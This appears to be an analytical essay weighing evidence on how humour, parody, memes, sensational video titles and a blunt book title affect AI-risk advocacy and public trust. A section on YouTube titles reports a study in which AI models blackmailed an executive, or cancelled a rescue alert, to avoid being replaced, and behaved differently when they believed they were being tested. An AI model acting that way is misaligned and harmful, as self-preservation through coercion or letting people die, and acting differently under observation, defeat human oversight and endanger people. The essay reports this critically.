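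If *a* is the amount by which a joke raises amusement, *b* is the change in likability that goes with each point of amusement, and *c* is the direct effect, then the total is *ab* + *c*. For the satirical cartoon, that is 0.32 × 0.48 − 0.19, or about −0.04. The same sum for every version, using the coefficients that Frank and colleagues report, gives these results in points on the seven-point scales:

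| Version | Rating | Through amusement | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | Likability | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Humanised cars | Likability | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Both | Likability | +0.25 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Satire | Legitimacy | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Humanised cars | Legitimacy | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Both | Legitimacy | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

All six totals are slightly negative. Frank and colleagues don't test them, but with about 550 people per version, the margin of error is roughly 0.17 points for likability and 0.22 for legitimacy, and every total falls within it. The cartoon therefore gives no good evidence that humour raised or lowered Devon's standing on average.

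Another analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion. Frank and colleagues reversed the chain to test whether the jokes made Devon more likable and whether this made the post seem funnier. The estimated effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero for every version, as was the equivalent effect for legitimacy. They took this as support for their view that amusement leads to liking. But the first link in the reversed chain is the joke's total effect on likability, so the chain would show no effect whenever a joke left average likability unchanged, even if people laugh more at the jokes of someone they already like.

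The joke may still have helped with the people who found it funny. If 40 of 100 viewers found a joke funny and rated the scientist 0.9 points higher because of it, while the other 60 were irritated and rated the scientist 0.6 points lower, the gain and the loss would both total 36 points. The average wouldn't change, but the people who laughed would then rate the scientist much higher than those who didn't.

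The results could equally mean that some people are well disposed towards scientists, cartoons or surveys and give high scores for everything. Even the version without a joke scored above the midpoint for amusement, which suggests that the scale was picking up some general goodwill. Participants were randomly assigned to see a joke or not, but their amusement could not be assigned, so this part of the analysis is correlational, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge. Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests* (2025) repeats the warning. According to a picture caption in the same article, participants rated the comical post as more legitimate than the humourless one, but the study's coefficients imply that they rated it as slightly less legitimate.

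If amusement improves ratings, a better joke might bring a net gain. On the figures above, the satirical cartoon would have needed to raise amusement by about 0.4 points instead of 0.32 for likability to break even. The cars that told jokes would have needed about 0.7 instead of 0.53. Neither target looks far off, which raises the question of how funnier or sharper jokes would perform.

### Satire that sounds hostile

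Frank and colleagues used only gentle satire because they feared that harsher satire would backfire. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*. They randomly assigned 723 people to hear gentle satire, harsh satire or no satire in a clip of a scientist talking about enhanced geothermal systems, a renewable energy technology. Professional writers of science comedy supplied the jokes.

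The University of Utah's *New Study Explores How Satirical Humor Affects Trust in Scientists* reports that listeners heard more aggression in both satirical clips than in the plain one, and that the more aggression they heard, the less they trusted the scientist. Yeo and colleagues conclude that scientists who use satire may seem less trustworthy than those who don't, probably because they sound more aggressive. As with amusement in the cartoon experiment, the researchers could randomise the jokes but not how hostile people found them. People who distrusted the scientist from the start may have been quicker to hear aggression.

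The result for gentle satire is the bigger problem for anyone planning to joke about AI, because it means a speaker can't rely on a mild joke sounding mild. How the audience hears it may depend on whom the joke is about. Much satire about AI targets technology companies and their executives, and people who already dislike them may forgive or even enjoy some aggression, while people who work in technology or like the products may not.

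### A public agency tries to be funny

*When government science organizations violate expectations* (Essary, Lu and Cushing, 2026) used jokes that people found much funnier than the cartoon. In a pilot study with 602 people, posts that opened with a joke scored 1.44 points higher for amusement on a seven-point scale than posts without one, nearly three times the largest increase in the experiment by Frank and colleagues.

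In the main experiment, 798 American adults saw a message on X from an invented Department of Wildlife Conservation about climate change, contact between people and wild animals, or human-caused wildfires. Half saw a single post with the facts and a link. The other half first saw a post with a joke about someone doing something that harms wildlife, followed by a row of emojis showing the shocked reaction of, for example, the affected animal. They then saw the same factual post.

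The jokes lowered the department's perceived trustworthiness by 0.35 points out of seven, from about 5.9 without a joke to about 5.6 with one, so most people trusted it either way. Perceived expertise fell by 0.37 points on the same scale, and likability didn't change. Both drops are small but not trivial, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary.

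Essary and colleagues explain the loss of trust by readers' expectations. They asked participants how far the post departed from the way such an organisation normally writes and whether the surprise was unpleasant. The jokes raised the departure score by 1.5 points and made the surprise slightly less welcome, and both changes were associated with lower trust. Their tables list the total effect on trustworthiness as −0.54, but this sums only the two effects that run through expectations. Including the direct effect of +0.18 brings the total to −0.36, which matches the simple comparison between the two groups.

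Part of this explanation is nearly circular. One of the questions about expectations was whether the post was "appropriate for a government science organization", and answering no is close to saying that the source isn't credible. The joking version was also longer, because it had an extra post. But neither problem affects the main finding that adding these jokes somewhat reduced trust in the department.

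The joke about climate change lowered trustworthiness by about 0.5 points, the one about wildfires by about 0.3 and the one about wild animals by about 0.14, counting both direct and indirect effects. Climate change was the most politically divisive of the three subjects, and people in the pilot had also found its joke the least funny. Either could explain the larger drop in trustworthiness.

If expectations matter, the same joke should harm the credibility of some speakers more than others. People don't expect an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes to write like a government department, so jokes should harm it less than they would a university research centre, which people expect to be formal. An organisation may also be able to change what people expect of it. The real US National Park Service regularly jokes on social media, and its followers presumably know this, whereas the invented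 wildlife department had no history. Essary and colleagues advise agencies against abrupt shifts in tone, but not against all jokes.

### Memes about penicillin

The experiments so far measured what people thought of the speaker. Bunquin's 2025 dissertation, *Funny, Felt, Familiar*, also looked at engagement and at how seriously people took the subject. It contains two studies of short science videos, an observational study followed by a randomised experiment.

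Bunquin analysed 1,025 TikTok videos from 2024 by popular science creators and recorded which features of meme culture each one used. About 22% contained humour. After allowing for differences between creators, topics and formats, videos with humour got about 28% more likes per day, 30% more shares and 21% more comments, but not significantly more views. Videos that imitated a familiar social media format, such as lip-syncing to a popular sound, got 51% more views, as well as more likes, shares and comments.

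By contrast, videos that used or mentioned films, television or celebrities got about 35% fewer views and 16% fewer comments. The dissertation's abstract lists this remixing of popular culture among the predictors of engagement but omits that the association was negative. Humour was associated with a stronger response from people who watched, and a recognisable format with more viewers. These findings are correlations, and creators may save their jokes for subjects that would have been popular anyway. Still, they count against the assumption that a joke by itself brings a science video more viewers.

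Bunquin randomly assigned 636 Americans aged 18 to 25 to watch one of three videos about penicillin allergies. All three videos used the same script and the voice of the same real doctor, and lasted under a minute. The plain version had stock footage with a voice-over. The second put the doctor on screen in front of the footage. The third added animated memes, sound effects, background music popular on TikTok and a hashtag. The results cover 610 participants, because Bunquin removed 26 who had rushed through the survey or failed an attention check.

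This design comes closest to the comparison that the argument over AI memes needs, because the claim stays the same while the packaging changes. The group averages were:

| | Plain | Doctor on screen | Full of memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Positive feelings (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Doctor's warmth (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Doctor's competence (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
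| Perceived risk (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The memes made the video funnier, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and left people feeling slightly worse. They barely changed what viewers thought of the doctor or how risky they thought a penicillin allergy was.

The group averages are a safer guide than Bunquin's conclusion that memes raised trust in the doctor through viewers' feelings and lowered it through humour. The signs of these indirect effects contradict the dissertation's own figures. The memes raised amusement by 0.57 points, and each point of amusement was associated with 0.10 points more perceived competence, so the effect through humour should be about +0.06, but Bunquin reports −0.04. The effect through feelings should be slightly negative, but Bunquin reports a positive number. Recalculating all the indirect effects and adding the direct effect gives a total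 of about −0.05 points of perceived competence, which agrees with the averages in the table.

This is the only experiment described here that bears directly on how seriously people take an issue, and it doesn't support the dismissal hypothesis. Viewers of the meme-filled video worried about the allergy as much as the other participants did. But they were hearing from a qualified doctor about an undisputed danger that most of them knew little about beforehand, and the memes gave them no reason to suspect that penicillin allergies were made up.

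Comparing the experiments also suggests that how funny a joke is doesn't, on its own, predict its effect on the speaker's credibility. The wildlife posts raised amusement far more than the self-driving car material did, but only the posts clearly lowered the speaker's credibility. Bunquin's memes were much funnier than the plain video and changed credibility very little. The speakers, subjects and media all differed, so it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered.

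### Replacement.AI

People in these experiments knew that the post came from a scientist, a doctor or a government department. Parody outside the laboratory often hides its source, as a campaign in New York and San Francisco did in autumn 2025.

The advertiser, Replacement.AI, was an invented company. It had an account on X from 25 September, and a billboard appeared in Times Square at about the same time. Others followed in San Francisco, including two on top of a bar in the Castro district, as SFist reported. One showed a childlike drawing of a child in bed, with robot arms reaching out from underneath. In the text, the company boasted that its AI does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, romances her and makes deepfakes of her, and added that this was "totally legal". On the other billboard, the company thanked artists for donating their life's work to its AI and assured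 them that their generosity had not gone unnoticed, "Just uncompensated lmao."

The website went further, saying on its home page that humans were "no longer necessary" and describing them as "Stupid. Smelly. Squishy." It advertised Humbert, a chatbot for children with the same name as the child abuser who narrates the novel *Lolita*. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* reports that the site promised people pastimes such as "machine worship" and "preparing your body for biofuel sacrifice" in the post-human future. Visitors could beg for a place in the company's bunker by recording a video about why humans deserve to be replaced.

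Some of the site's material was real. It quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to Landymore, in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard*, it also quoted OpenAI's statement to the British government that the company could not train leading models without copyrighted material. Mixing real and satirical material helps the satire because readers can't be sure which lines are exaggerated, but it also makes the site harder to recognise as a joke.

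The campaign also had a serious request, which was that visitors use a form on its site to write to their representatives about unsafe AI development. Broke-Ass Stuart's *The AI Billboard Wars in San Francisco* (2025) reported that a language model helped with the letter. Gazetteer SF's reporter said they were let down that such an elaborate campaign led to an auto-filled form. Landymore and SFist both described the jokes at length without mentioning the form, so many of their readers would have learned about the bunker but not the letter.

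The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers* noted that the makers hid their identities. When the television station KRON4 enquired, someone calling himself the company's humble unpaid intern gave a name that matched that of the communications director of the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. The match suggests a link to the institute but doesn't establish who devised the campaign or paid for it.

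### People who missed the joke

A photograph of the billboard about the daughter spread widely after the influencer Matt Bernstein posted it. It then reached Reddit, where, according to Landymore, the joke was "lost on many users". Gazetteer SF described a Reddit thread where people took the billboard seriously and the discussion turned into an argument about media literacy. One participant complained that nobody recognised it as satire.

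The comments are good evidence that some people took the billboard literally, but they can't show what share did. People who think a company is selling an AI to romance children have more reason to comment than people who get the joke. Many commenters had also seen only a photograph of the billboard, not the website, which made the satire obvious.

Their mistake was reasonable, because a real company called Artisan had been running "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards in San Francisco since December 2024. Its other slogans included "Artisans won't complain about work-life balance", according to Gizmodo's *AI Firm's 'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboard Campaign Sparks Outrage*. Artisan sells software for sales and customer service, and the advertisements were a real attempt to win customers. But the company didn't follow its own slogan, since it employed 35 people and was looking for 22 more, according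 to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*.

Artisan was also using provocation. Broke-Ass Stuart, a San Francisco website, judged that the company had set out to enrage people for free publicity and had succeeded, drawing national news coverage, more internet searches for its name and almost entirely hostile feedback. Senator Bernie Sanders asked how the displaced workers were supposed to survive. A company can tolerate this hostility because it needs only a few business customers, and most of the people it offends were never going to buy anything. An advocate who wants a law passed can't disregard the public so easily.

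Artisan's real billboards against hiring humans were also already as exaggerated as a parody would normally be. A passer-by who has seen one can't infer that the next billboard is a joke merely because it is outrageous.

The same thing happened to Abby Connect, a Las Vegas company that offers both human and AI receptionists. Its chief executive, Nathan Strum, disliked Artisan's slogan and answered it with a campaign called "Stop Firing Humans". The campaign included bus shelter advertisements for Nurture OS, a fake app that would raise children for their parents. A line at the bottom of the app's website read "If You Want This App, You're A Bad Parent". Strum told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that people still believed the app was real and argued about it online (*This Las Vegas company launched an anti-AI campaign in San Francisco*).

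Two comedians in New York, Harris Alterman and Dave Ross, avoided the problem by showing people how they made the joke. In June 2026, they put up subway advertisements for ten invented technology companies, with slogans such as "What if forks were spoons?" from cutlery.ai. Their video of the installation, which let viewers see that the advertisements were fake, got 5 million views and more than 250,000 likes, according to *Fake AI ads in the West 4th Street subway station unite commuters* (Li, 2026). The joke was about the emptiness of AI advertising rather than the danger of AI, so its popularity indicates irritation with the industry more than fear of AI.

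People who miss the joke and think Replacement.AI is a real company probably become more hostile to AI companies and more willing to regulate them. That may suit the campaign, but their new opinion rests on a false belief, and they may feel cheated when they learn the truth. As long as the campaign's creators stay anonymous, the damage to any particular group is limited, but no group gains credibility from the campaign either.

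Nobody appears to have measured whether Replacement.AI's billboards changed anyone's opinion, and none of the coverage reports how many people used the form. A cheap test would be to show randomly chosen groups the same photograph of a billboard, labeled as satire for some and unlabeled for others, and then ask about AI companies, AI regulation and whether the advertisement was real. A group that saw no billboard would provide the baseline.

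### From self-driving cars to extinction

The lesson about averages from these results applies fully to a meme in which AI kills everyone, because it is arithmetic. People who enjoyed a joke can be enthusiastic about it even if its average effect on everyone who saw it was zero or negative. The specific numbers are much less applicable to such a meme.

One reason is that people don't generally doubt that wildfires or allergies exist. Many do doubt that AI could cause human extinction, and some of them will look for signs of whether the speaker means it. They may treat a joke as evidence about the claim itself as well as the speaker's manners. The larger loss of trust after the climate change joke fits this idea, but the weakness of that joke could explain the loss equally well.

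Extinction is also a different kind of threat. Essary and colleagues, like Bunquin, draw on the theory that people find something funny when it breaks a rule or an expectation but seems harmless. Self-driving cars that complain about their passengers easily seem harmless. Extinction does only if the viewer feels safe from it, at least for the moment. If the theory is right, jokes about extinction will seem funniest to people who consider it remote, and a meme could become popular precisely because it worries nobody. The theory can't fully explain the appeal of such memes, since people who fear extinction from AI also make and enjoy them. But it gives a reason to be wary of treating laughter as a step towards concern.

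All four experiments showed participants the material once and questioned them in the same survey, so none could detect whether a hundred jokes over a year have a different effect from one. Bunquin mentions earlier research in which people discounted a humorous message at first but were more persuaded later, because the humour had made it easier to remember. A test of extinction memes would therefore need to question people again after some weeks. It would also need to ask about other advocates, since a joke could leave its author's reputation intact but make people take the next scientist who warns about AI less seriously.

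## Sensational video titles

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers. At the Frame Fellowship's closing event, he described a video about an experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The video flopped at first, when its title contained the word "blackmail". Spartz had found a more extreme result deep in the research paper, so he changed the word to "murder". By his account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, the video then reached 10 million views.

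### Was it murder?

Anthropic ran the experiment in 2025 on 16 leading models, including some from its competitors. Each model worked inside a fictional company and could read the company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

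The "murder" came from a second scenario, in which an executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models would cancel it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to happen in reality than the blackmail scenario. It also wrote that it had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer other options.

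"Murder" is a defensible word for what the models did within the story, and Lawfare, a legal publication, also used it. A model that cancels a rescue because the man's death would prevent its shutdown has done more than fail to help him. FOX 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, is milder than the behaviour because "let humans die" suggests inaction, and cancelling an alert is an action.

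The title misleads people about the victim, who didn't exist. If a pilot crashes a flight simulator, passengers have good reason to worry about that pilot, but a headline about a plane crash would still be wrong. The earlier title, preserved in the name of Spartz's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, had the same fault, because no AI had blackmailed a researcher. The new word made the error worse and drew attention to the most artificial result in the study.

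The video only partly corrects the impression. According to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), Spartz tells viewers that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee" before he explains that this was an experiment. He calls the prompts "totally neutral," but a neutrally worded prompt can still describe a situation with only two options, and he leaves out Anthropic's warning about forced choices.

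A streamer who watched the opening concluded that this was "actually happening now", according to a transcript on Cockatoo, a transcription site. One reaction proves little, but it shows that a viewer can take the claim literally.

Spartz did report that telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. He also reported that the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it believed the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it thought it was being tested. That difference is a reason not to dismiss the study as play-acting. His title was therefore a selective and misleading description of a real finding. "AI Models Let a Man Die in a Test" would have kept most of the shock without suggesting a real victim.

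It is less clear how many of the 10 million views came from the new word. Spartz changed the title of one video and its views rose, but videos that start slowly sometimes take off once YouTube recommends them to the right viewers. Google's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* warns that click-through rates may differ because of where people saw a video rather than because of its title or image. Research on whether sensational headlines attract more readers is also mixed. The title probably helped, given how much views rose, but one video can't show by how much.

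### A video with a worse problem

Another video, about extinction risk, was criticised for its content. It had received only praise on LessWrong until a reader there objected to its claim of a "70% chance of extinction", which it attributed to two chatbots. The critic found that the video's makers had asked for an answer to be restated in a more entertaining, blunt and short form. When a newer model gave a lower estimate of 40 to 50%, they asked it to be completely honest, blunt and realistic, and it gave humanity a 30 to 40% chance of survival. Because the estimate changed so much with the wording of the request, viewers can learn very little from it about the danger.

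The critic also objected to a claim that AI deception can be undetectable. The claim rested on an Anthropic study of models with hidden bad behaviour, but later research showed that simple checks of a model's internal activity could catch such models. The footage also seemed chosen to frighten viewers.

The critic accepted that popular videos have to give up some precision, and admitted that their own careful introduction to AI risk had not gone viral. But they objected that LessWrong members would have harshly criticized an equally misleading video that argued for the opposite conclusion. Advocates can fairly apply this test to their own side. Spartz's title would pass it more easily than the 70% figure, because adding the word "simulated" would fix the title, but no rewording would make the chatbots' answers evidence.

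### ControlAI's paid collaborations

ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that another, a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow, received 1.8 million. These figures alone do not show that sensational titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" accounted for the difference.

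But that video came from a fairly small channel, Siliconversations, and had no more than about 80,000 views when another creator compared ControlAI's collaborations in September 2025. By then, the soberly titled *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, made with the much bigger channel Rational Animations, had about 1.4 million views. It is probably the collaboration that later reached 1.6 million. The SciShow episode had an alarming title, "We've Lost Control of AI", but SciShow already had a large audience. The views follow the size of the channel more closely than the tone of the title.

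The 17-second video got more viewers to act. Its trick was to email a political representative with a tool that ControlAI had built, and viewers sent more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. The Rational Animations video led to far fewer, according to the same creator, who had spoken to people at both organisations. He thought this was because the smaller video was entirely about sending the email. Its title exaggerates what one email can achieve, but the video did show viewers the trick it advertised.

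The SciShow episode provoked complaints about trust. fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down* pointed out that the host, Hank Green, read the Center for AI Safety's statement almost word for word but omitted "extinction". Viewers got an alarming title with a softened version of the experts' claim. Green later told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it was silly to believe AI would kill us. A rebuttal video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, linked the sponsor to industry propaganda that distracts people from present harms such as disinformation. Both critics were hostile, and their complaints don't show how the episode's 1.8 million viewers reacted overall.

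### How a channel tests its thumbnails

To separate the effect of packaging from the effect of an existing audience, a channel can show different versions of the packaging for the same video. AI in Context, a channel published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, does this with thumbnails, the small images that appear with titles. Its procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The team launches a video with two or three thumbnails, and YouTube shows different ones to different viewers.
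2. The team waits about six hours, because the results often shift between the third hour and the sixth. If one thumbnail is clearly failing, they drop it early without waiting for statistical significance.
3. If a thumbnail or the video is doing well, they make more like it. If nothing is working, they try something more different.
4. They also change titles, but usually at another time, so that they can tell which change made the difference.
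5. If there are too few views for the test to be informative, they sometimes stop and leave the best thumbnail in place.

A video can go through dozens of thumbnails. The team found it hard to predict which would win, and made at least two of its first three winning thumbnails after launch.

Such a test selects the image that leads the people who see it to watch the most, which isn't necessarily the most frightening one. AI in Context found that large text worked well, graphs worked surprisingly well, and the host's face helped only sometimes. But a thumbnail that made people trust the channel less would still win if enough of them clicked.

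Testing many images also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a channel shows each of 30 thumbnails to 1,000 people, and all of them have a true click rate of 5%. By chance alone, the best will typically score about 6.4%, which looks like an improvement of more than a quarter. Dropping images that score poorly early on adds to the problem, since some of them were just unlucky.

Platforms discourage some misleading titles. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2019 draft) describes the decline of Upworthy, a website whose headlines withheld the interesting part of a story to make people click. Upworthy had more than 80 million visitors a month in late 2013, when Facebook began demoting stories that readers quickly abandoned. A year later it had 20 million. Emotional headlines continued to spread. A ranking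 system that demotes what people quickly abandon may therefore not demote a video with a "murder" title if viewers click, hear about a simulated killing and keep watching.

Following audience metrics can also change what a creator makes. Spartz has moved from covering AI industry developments to telling stories about how superhuman AI could take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

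AI in Context had other worries that a click test couldn't settle. When it released *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, the team wondered whether it had found the right level of "seriousness and levity", and whether people it trusted would find the arguments serious enough to want others to see them.

### Ranking channels by cost

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to include quality in a single score. They multiplied a channel's viewing time by three judgements and compared the result with its costs:

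score = (views × length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*𝒻 × *Q*ₘ) ÷ cost in dollars

*Q*ₐ is the importance of the audience, where an average person in the world counts as 1. *Q*𝒻 is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a long-established AI-safety YouTuber. *Q*ₘ is how closely the message matches what the scorer wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1.

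Good channels scored about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and Spartz's was among the best. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about eight minutes per dollar, but that figure isn't adjusted for quality and excludes the cost of making the video. Others have used such numbers to attract creators and money. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a creator boot camp, advertised about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as "attention arbitrage".

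The scores could change greatly with different data. A creator of short clips objected that the ranking gave him 18 viewer minutes per dollar, while his own viewing data gave 160, even with the ranking's higher estimate of his costs. The scores also relied on subjective judgements of quality. Miles's audience received the highest rating partly because about 50 people all named him first when asked about AI-safety YouTubers. Most of them were at a San Francisco workspace or social event, so they weren't typical viewers.

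A more basic objection was that minutes of viewing don't measure persuasion. One commenter compared counting them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another pointed out that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds. The creator who had compared the emails proposed adding the share of viewers who took the requested action, which would have put Siliconversations at or near the top. He acknowledged that this could undervalue videos that start someone on a career change that takes years.

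Abramovitch replied that viewing time was an imperfect measure of engagement, and that people seldom act because of a video lasting a minute or less. Spartz supported him by pointing out that companies pay far more per view to sponsor long videos than short ones, presumably because long videos sell more. That is indirect evidence of influence, but buying a product is different from believing a claim about extinction.

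The ranking also counts only people who watch, so it leaves out anyone who saw the title, thought it ridiculous and scrolled past. If a new title doubles a video's views, and viewers watch as much of it as before, the video's score doubles unless the scorer also lowers a quality rating.

### People who see only the title

A large audience can make up for a very low rate of persuasion. If ControlAI's own videos had 8,000 different viewers and persuaded 5% of them to take AI existential risk more seriously, that would be 400 people. A collaboration with 1.6 million viewers would need a net gain of only 0.025%, or one viewer in 4,000, to match that number.

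Suppose the collaboration does much better than that and has a net gain of 1%, or 16,000 people. Its overall effect also depends on the people who saw the title but didn't click. According to Google, half of all channels and videos on YouTube have click-through rates between 2% and 10%. At 5%, a video with 1.6 million views would have appeared on screens 32 million times, and 30.4 million of those appearances would have led to no click. If each appearance reached a different person, the title would cancel out the gain of 16,000 by making one in 1,900 non-viewers take the issue less seriously.

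| Click-through rate | People who see only the title | Losses that cancel a gain of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.4 million | 1 in 4,900 |
| 5% | 30.4 million | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10% | 14.4 million | 1 in 900 |

The real number of people is smaller, because YouTube shows the same title to some people several times and many views come from elsewhere, such as links on other websites. If each person saw the title four times on average, the middle row would have 7.6 million non-viewers and would break even at about one in 475. Some non-viewers might also become more concerned because of the title, which would count in its favour.

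A creator choosing between a sober and a sensational title needs to compare the two titles' effects on non-viewers, because many people will see the sober title without clicking too. Suppose 32 million people see the title, and 3% would click on the sober one and 5% on the sensational one. The sensational title brings 640,000 extra viewers, and if the video wins over 1% of them, the gain is 6,400 people. That gain disappears if the sensational title turns 6,400 more non-viewers against the issue than the sober one would, which is one in 4,750.

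### Research on clickbait and trust

Even a tiny effect matters at this scale, though few people who scroll past a title probably give it any thought. Munger and colleagues (2020) tested whether clickbait lowers trust in the media. About 1,660 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, took part in the experiment. An eye-catching Facebook advertisement drew a separate sample, of whom 1,232 completed the survey. This second group was useful because everyone in it had already clicked on something designed to grab attention.

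The researchers randomly assigned people to a headline and had them open the story beneath it. One plain headline was "Trump economic policies working", and its clickbait version was "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" The other pair was about the policies not working. All four headlines led to the same neutral report on employment figures. A fifth group read about sport. Afterwards, everyone rated online and traditional media from 0 to 100 and answered a question about how much they trusted each.

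The clickbait headlines had no detectable effect on trust in either sample, and they didn't change how people felt about the political parties or how much they remembered. This counts against the idea that a single sensational headline does obvious damage. But the questions were about the media in general, and a reader could lose trust in one website without trusting the others less. The headlines were also much milder than "murder", and everyone opened the story, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect on people who see only a title.

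*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* compared people who saw only a headline with people who also saw the article. In its first experiment, 629 American adults saw an accurate, questioning or exaggerated headline about white wine and skin cancer. The exaggerated headline, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", came from a *Cosmopolitan* story about research that had found a modest increase in risk.

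Among people shown the accurate headline, those who also read the article scored 0.73 points higher on a three-question memory test than those who saw only the headline. Among people shown the exaggerated headline, reading the article made almost no difference to the score. Viewers of Spartz's video might similarly remember the murder but forget that it was simulated, although a news article about wine isn't closely comparable to the video. The headlines had no detectable effect on how much at risk people thought they were, even among those who saw only the headline. The experiment didn't measure trust in the publication.

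Neither study could have detected losses as small as those in the table. If half the public already takes AI existential risk seriously, an experiment would need about 14 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of one person in 1,900. A creator can, however, measure how many views are lost by using an accurate title. Spartz could test a title with "murder" against one with "murder in a test" on the same video.

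## A blunt book title: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die, but they give no date.

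Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger version of the usual case for worrying about misaligned AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, without understanding how the result works, so they conclude that nobody can choose what a superintelligence would want. Whatever it wanted, it could probably get more of it by taking the Earth's resources and removing the people who might interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to launching a spacecraft, which engineers can't repair once it has left. They want governments to stop everyone from building one, though they hope narrower AI can still help with medicine.

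Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as writing of their title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Yet on the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that the title doesn't express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save the friend. But an author, unlike someone shouting a warning, has time to add qualifications, so a reader can fairly take the title as a claim to certainty.

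### Why Yudkowsky and Soares chose bluntness

People who worry about superintelligence often hear that they should talk about lost jobs, deepfakes or bioterrorism instead. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons against this. First, listeners notice when speakers aren't moved by their own arguments, and trust them less. Second, the tactic seems unnecessary to him. At one dinner, guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Third, rules against deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to lead the public from familiar problems to superintelligence.

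These are good reasons to mention extinction, but only the first, that people should say what they believe, has much bearing on how confidently to assert it. The honest slogan depends on the speaker's view. A hedged title would misstate Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone would be just as dishonest to use their title.

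In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares adds that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and treat the subject accordingly. His main evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. But famous people they emailed unsolicited rarely answered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

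The endorsements are better evidence about the book than about its title, because the endorsers could judge more than the title. People who thought the book absurd could also have declined to endorse it, and a count of endorsements would not show their reasons. Still, if a strong version of the dismissal hypothesis were true, we would expect fewer endorsements from former officials with reputations to protect.

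Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the US Defense Department's AI centre, endorsed the book despite doubting the claim in its title. He wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a promising industry, and that annual reports are a strange response to a threat to everyone's life. He concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations. The friend later became somewhat more sympathetic to bluntness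 because of the book's endorsements, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

In his review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that both camps say what they honestly believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Advocates on either side have a motive to believe that their honest message is also the effective one, so their confidence is weak evidence that it is.

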